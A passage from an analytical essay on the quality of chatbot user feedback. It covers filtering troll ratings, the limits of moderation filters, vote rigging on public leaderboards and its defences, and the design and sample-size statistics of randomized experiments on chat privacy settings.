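Under these conditions, half of the users were trolls and there was very little data. Filtering helped much less with BlenderBot 3's real feedback. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it agreed with crowdworkers' judgments 80.7% of the time. Removing users whose ratings often contradicted the model's predictions raised this to 82.0%. Training on about 23,000 ratings from crowdworkers instead gave 88.8%, and combining the two gave 89.2%. The crowdworkers' ratings had an advantage because the test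 measured agreement with other crowdworkers. Even so, the small gain from filtering suggests that trolls weren't the main problem with the users' ratings.

Xu and colleagues conclude that much of the feedback in adversarial conversations is genuine. Crowdworkers agreed that 91.7% of the replies users liked in ordinary conversations were good, compared with 80.9% in adversarial ones. But they also judged fewer of the unrated replies in adversarial conversations to be good (76.6%, compared with 84.8%), so much of the gap comes from worse replies. When users marked a reply as off topic, crowdworkers disagreed about equally often in both kinds of conversation.

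Abusive text is a bigger problem if the model learns to imitate users. When the team trained a smaller BlenderBot on users' messages, the share of its replies that the reward model classified as good fell from 83.3% to 79.0%. Training on the bot's own replies, labeled good or bad by the reward model, raised that share to 90.4%. A developer can therefore keep an abusive user's ratings without training the model to imitate their messages.

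### What crude filters remove

The simplest filter deletes everything a detector flags. In the audit of LMSYS-Chat-1M, this would remove 44,999 messages, about 31,500 of which weren't mistreatment. Moderation software is an especially poor guide to mistreatment. Of 223 messages it had flagged for harassment or hate and the pattern list had missed, only 8.1% were aimed at the assistant. Most of the rest were requests for toxic content. A developer may have good reason to keep those requests out of training too, but someone who used these flags to count or ban people who abuse the chatbot would usually be wrong.

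Only 11.5% of the messages that word lists flagged for profanity were real mistreatment, and only 16.5% of those flagged as aggressive demands were. Many of the supposed demands were ordinary prompts that asked for a yes or no answer. Requiring both detectors to agree raised the share of messages flagged as harassment that were aimed at the assistant from 8.1% to 35.0%, but would discard most of the true cases.

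Filtering by user can also remove a minority's preferences from the data. Suppose 90% of users prefer long replies and 10% prefer short ones. A reward model trained on everyone will predict that the long reply wins, so people who like short replies might contradict it in 70% of their votes. A rule that drops anyone who disagrees with the model more than half the time would remove all of them, and the next reward model would learn that everybody likes long replies. Ju and colleagues avoided this problem because their messages had agreed labels, which matters of taste don't have. A safer filter would judge users only on comparisons with a clear answer, such as a good reply against a garbled one.

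User-level filters also need an account or a random code to link each person's ratings, so they can't work in a fully anonymous channel.

### Manipulated votes in public arenas

Votes on a public leaderboard are worth faking because a high rank brings a company publicity and customers. Several teams have estimated how hard this would be, using copies of old votes to avoid affecting the real rankings. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that roughly a thousand false votes could change the order of leading models on Chatbot Arena, as Arena was then called. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) estimated that hundreds would be enough, compared with about 1.7 million real votes. Hiding the models' names makes manipulation harder but doesn't prevent it.

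Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, found that an attacker could raise a model by as many as 45 places by combining methods. They used a smaller set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models and let the attacker add up to 10,000 more, so the largest jumps would take far more effort on the live site. Gains of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes.

Rankings can also change without any cheating. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), removing 0.003% of the votes can be enough to change which models rank highest. In a case study the paper describes, replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. When models are nearly tied, a few votes decide the order, so a change of rank may reflect a trivial difference in quality. Publishing the margin of error beside each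 rank would make small manipulations less rewarding.

The effect of false votes on a reward model depends more on where they fall than on how many there are. A thousand false votes spread evenly across 1.7 million votes would be 0.06% of the data and hardly matter. If they all concerned one narrow subject with only 2,000 honest votes, they would make up a third of the data on that subject.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* describes several defences. A leaderboard site can require a login, limit how many votes each account casts, ask voters to prove they are human, and look for accounts with unusual voting patterns. Chatbot Arena already had some of these defences and was adding others in January 2025, when its operators knew of no attempts to manipulate its rankings. None of the defences stops an attacker with enough money to hire real people,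 but together they make an attack much more expensive.

Looking for unusual votes works less well against attackers who imitate ordinary voters. The site can counter this by adding small random errors to the ranking it publishes, which makes imitation easier to spot but the leaderboard less accurate. As with other filters, honest voters with unusual tastes may look suspicious.

Requiring a login may also change how people use the site, because they no longer feel anonymous. A site could limit this by letting anyone chat without an account and asking for a login only when a visitor wants their vote to count towards the ranking. It would then need to store the vote with the account, but not the conversation.

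## Testing a channel before relying on it

A developer can test how a channel's rules affect behaviour by changing one rule for some users of a single assistant and leaving it unchanged for the rest. Comparing logs from different sites, such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, can't isolate this effect because the sites' models, users and tasks also differ.

### Changing one property at a time

The developer first asks users for permission, then randomly assigns those who agree to one of two versions. If it assigned them first, more people might refuse the less private version, and the two groups would no longer be alike. *Reddit Conversation Laboratory*, which presents software for chatbot experiments on Reddit, uses the same order. Four experiments could each vary one property:

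- Audience: members of a family plan get either separate chat histories or a shared one.
- Identity: the company stores ratings under either the account name or a random code.
- Retention: the company deletes chats after either a day or a year.
- Notice: a reminder that ratings train the model appears either beside the rating buttons or only in the settings.

Each participant learns the real terms of their own version. The model, its instructions and its memory settings are the same in every version. In the audience experiment, the developer has to assign each family to a single version, because one person's history affects what the others see.

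When testing one property of a channel, it's easy to change something else by accident. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. For some, the chatbot remembered earlier sessions. It had nothing to remember in the first session, yet people in this group were already less inclined to take its advice than people in the control group. The researchers suspect that differences between the two chatbots' instructions were the cause. A developer can catch such mistakes by comparing the versions before the property being tested could have any effect.

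The speed at which replies appear also affects votes. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied compar:IA, a French government site where visitors vote between replies from two unnamed models. When a model had already answered the same prompt, the site randomly either generated a new reply, which appeared gradually, or replayed a stored one almost at once. Across the 265 texts that received decisive votes with both kinds of display, the win rate was 57% when the text appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared almost at once.

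A version that deletes chats quickly might have fewer stored replies to reuse, so more of its replies would appear gradually. The developer could then think that privacy had changed users' feedback when the cause was how the replies appeared.

### What existing experiments have varied

No published field experiment seems to have randomly assigned users of a live chatbot to different audiences, identity rules, retention periods or training notices. Companies may have run such tests without publishing them.

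The closest experiment on retention is a small one, *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025), in which 127 paid participants talked to a chatbot twice, about a day apart. One version called itself a stranger that wouldn't remember them, and the other a companion that would. When the first conversation was about loneliness, people were more comfortable with the stranger (5.96 against 5.20 out of 7). Comfort didn't detectably differ when they had discussed hobbies first. The versions also differed in how they described the relationship and whether they displayed the earlier chat, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of retention.

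The best model for testing the effect of an audience comes from outside chatbots. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026) reports an experiment in which 450 freelancers categorised images with AI recommendations. An evaluator's feedback would influence who got more work. When the evaluator could see only their accuracy, workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases. When the evaluator could also see how often they switched, this fell to 26.2%, and accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. The task, the AI and the pay were the same in both groups, so the design would carry over to chats, though the percentages wouldn't.

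Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg had 157 people evaluate written scenarios that varied seven features together, including retention, anonymisation and model training. Their results can show which terms people prefer, but not what people would type under those terms.

### What to measure

| Outcome | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Topics raised | Whether people ask about subjects they otherwise avoid | Whether the questions are sincere |
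| Sensitive disclosures | Whether people reveal more about themselves | Whether it's true |
| Rating rate | Whether a version encourages or discourages feedback | Whether the ratings are honest |
| Agreement between a rating and the user's later judgment | Whether ratings reflect considered judgment | What people who never rate think |
| Reuse or correction of the reply | Whether the user kept the reply or had to fix it | Whether a reply they kept was right |
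| Abuse | The cost of a version in mistreatment or corrupt feedback | Whether the version caused hostility or just stopped deterring it |

The developer should choose one main outcome in advance. If it tests six unrelated outcomes at the 5% level and the versions don't really differ, it still has a 26% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference.

Checking whether users' ratings agree with their later judgment comes closest to measuring what the developer wants to know. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asks for ratings right after a chat and again after a related event. If someone plans a trip with a chatbot, for example, a booking confirmation in their email triggers the second request. Eight people used the extension for two weeks and gave both ratings for 71 of 182 conversations. When their trust changed,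 it usually fell, and they attributed the changes to checking the answer or seeing the outcome, not just to the passage of time. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but the participants' explanations suggest waiting for an outcome before asking again.

Tracking users' email and browsing could make them feel watched. The extension keeps browsing data on users' devices unless they agree to share it, and a channel experiment would need at least that much protection in both versions.

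High agreement can also be misleading. If 80% of ratings and 80% of later judgments are positive, they will match 68% of the time even if they are unrelated. The developer should compare the observed agreement with this 68% baseline.

Reuse has a similar weakness when other people are watching. Workers in Almog's study rejected recommendations that would have improved their accuracy, so a fall in reuse doesn't necessarily mean the replies got worse.

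### Why more disclosure isn't proof of more truth

Suppose people whose chats disappear after a day report twice as much drinking as people whose chats last a year. The first group may be admitting what the second hides, but they may also be exaggerating for fun or testing how the chatbot reacts.

Survey researchers check answers against outside records, as Kreuter and colleagues did with university files, or ask the same question again. Asking again can expose careless guesses, because the answers change, but it won't expose a consistent lie, such as giving the same understated figure for drinking both times.

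A developer can find both kinds of error by checking what users say against records, but records exist for few subjects. For example, volunteers who ask for exercise advice could let the developer compare what they typed with their phones' step counts. This would require linking the chat to a person, so it couldn't validate a fully anonymous version of the channel.

People's own reports of their candour aren't a good test of a channel. In Cox and colleagues' experiment, both groups rated their honesty at about 6.5 out of 7, which left little room for a difference. Akbulut and colleagues found that people in all their groups described their conversations as about equally intimate. But the number of personal details in their messages rose by about 0.25 a day with the chatbot that had a memory and 0.16 with the control. The count was an exploratory measure, but it suggests that people don't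 always notice how much they are sharing.

Some disclosures are also useless to the developer. In *Disclose with Care*, participants who could edit their interview transcripts with an AI's help revealed fewer identifying details, with no loss of data quality. An experiment should therefore count facts that help answer the request separately from names and addresses.

The developer can also predict where a real gain in candour should appear. In *Mode Effects on Socially Desirable Responding in Web Surveys* (Berzelak and Vehovar, 2018), three experts rated how prone each of 89 survey questions was to socially desirable answers. The developer could rate chat topics the same way. If a more private version changed conversations about spreadsheets as much as conversations about drinking, something other than candour would probably explain the change.

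### How many users the test needs

Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of users who do something in each version. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 is (1.960 + 0.842)², where 1.960 comes from the 5% level and 0.842 from the 80% chance.

Suppose 1.0% of users abuse the chatbot in one version and 1.2% in the other. The formula gives about 42,700 users in each group. The groups have to be this large because, even at that size, they would contain only about 427 and 512 abusive users.

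Thumbs ratings are even rarer. Hong and colleagues' logs had one dislike per 600 sessions. Detecting a rise to one in 500, also an increase of a fifth, would take about 259,000 sessions in each group.

Even this assumes sessions are independent, but some people click far more than others. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of sessions per user and r is the correlation between sessions from the same user. With ten sessions per user and a correlation of 0.05, the required sample rises by 45%, to about 375,000 sessions.

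Detecting a change in the share of positive ratings is harder. At one rating per 600 sessions, each version would need 2.1 million sessions to collect the roughly 3,500 ratings needed to detect a rise from 70% to 73%. Asking a random sample of users directly would take far fewer sessions.

### When a version changes who rates

Random assignment makes the two groups of users comparable, but the users who rate may still differ between groups. Suppose each version has 100,000 users. With no reminder beside the buttons, 500 people rate and 75% of them click thumbs-up. With the reminder, 400 rate and 70% click thumbs-up. The reminder may have changed people's ratings, or it may have discouraged satisfied users from rating.

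If the reminder discourages some people from rating and never prompts anyone to rate, about 100 of the 500 raters in the first group would have stayed silent had they seen it. Without them, the share of thumbs-up in that group could be from 69%, if all 100 gave a thumbs-up, to 94%, if all gave a thumbs-down. Among people who would rate either way, the reminder could therefore have lowered approval by as much as 24 points or raised it by as much as 1.

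Chen and colleagues applied the same method, Lee bounds, to the French votes. They estimate that showing a reply at once lowered its chance of winning a decisive vote by 29 to 40 percentage points, even if it also affected who voted. These bounds are useful because the effect was so large. Most channel experiments will probably have smaller effects, so they need later judgments from people who didn't rate.

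Dropout causes the same problem. Berzelak and Vehovar randomly assigned 847 people to three survey methods, but 87% of those assigned to the online survey responded, compared with 61% of those assigned to the telephone survey. The respondents in each group had similar demographics, but they may not have been equally candid.

### How such tests mislead

Many users won't read a notice, and only those who do are likely to change their behaviour. If half of the users read it and abuse among them rises from 1.0% to 1.2%, the rate for the whole group rises only to 1.1%. Detecting that takes about 163,000 users per group, almost four times as many as detecting a rise to 1.2% across the whole group.

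Dropping the non-readers could skew the comparison, because people who read notices may differ from those who don't. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) uses a better approach in an experiment that gave randomly chosen workers access to Copilot, an AI tool. It reports the effect of being offered the tool on everyone in the group, and separately an estimate that adjusts for people who didn't use it. In the example, the effect on the whole group is 0.1 points. Half the group read the notice, so dividing by 0.5 gives an effect of 0.2 points for readers. This works only if the notice has no effect on people who didn't read it.

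The main comparison should likewise keep users who switch versions in the group they were assigned to. Someone assigned to the logged version, for example, might open a temporary chat to ask an embarrassing question. If the developer moved that person to the other group, the logged version would seem to attract fewer embarrassing questions than it really does. People can also tell friends in the other group about their version, which makes the two groups less distinct.

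People can mistake a novelty effect for a lasting one. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, even the control group disclosed more each day, so a company that compared the weeks before and after launching a private mode might credit the mode for an increase that comes with repeated use. Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) found in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* that students took more care when a panel warned them about personal details, but the panel always came in the second session, so practice may explain some of the change. A developer should run both versions at the same time for several weeks and check whether the difference lasts.

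Researchers testing a channel can also mislead participants by promising more privacy than they give. Cox and colleagues told people in the stranger group that the chatbot wouldn't retain their conversations, but logged every message for debugging and word counts. An ethics board approved the study, and the researchers didn't read the messages. A company that did this to real users would be collecting secrets under false pretenses, which is unethical even if the data is useful.

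It would also spoil later experiments, because real deletion may seem to make no difference once users stop believing the company's promises. Asking participants at the end what they thought would happen to their chats helps distinguish a promise that had no effect from one that nobody believed.

### Combining two channels

A developer can use more than one channel. Survey organisations often collect some answers online and others by telephone, then estimate how much the method changes the answers. In *The Golden Double Standard*, Gittelman, Lange and colleagues compared 1,008 telephone respondents with about 70,000 online ones. They asked another 998 people how much the average person would misreport on each question. Across 17 questions, these predictions correlated strongly (0.88) with the gap between telephone and online answers.

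Different people answered by each method, though, so some of the gap may come from differences between the groups. A correction based on the predictions also went too far for some questions, such as those asking people to rate their health. The researchers then checked their model against large national surveys, but several of those used interviewers and could share the same bias.

Giving some people both channels avoids confusing the channel with the people who use it. Suppose 75% of ordinary ratings are positive. The developer randomly picks 1,000 raters and also asks them about the same reply on a private form:

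| | Private: satisfied | Private: dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rating: thumbs-up | 660 | 90 |
| Ordinary rating: thumbs-down | 20 | 230 |

Only 68% report being satisfied on the private form, so the developer would subtract 7 points from the ordinary ratings. This difference has a standard error of 1.0 point. With two separate groups of 1,000, the standard error would be 2.0 points, and each group would need nearly four times as many people to match the precision of the overlapping group.

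People may repeat their first answer to seem consistent, which would make the difference between their answers look too small. To check for this, the developer can randomize which question comes first and compare only the first answers. It should also estimate the difference separately for each topic, since a correction based mostly on feedback about spreadsheets would be too small for advice about drinking.

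The table also gives error rates, which a developer can use to correct a reward model. Of the people who clicked thumbs-up, 12% said in private that they were dissatisfied, and 8% of those who clicked thumbs-down said they were satisfied. Correcting for these rates treats the private answers as true, so the developer should first check, for some of the 1,000 people, which of their two answers better matches what they think after using the reply.
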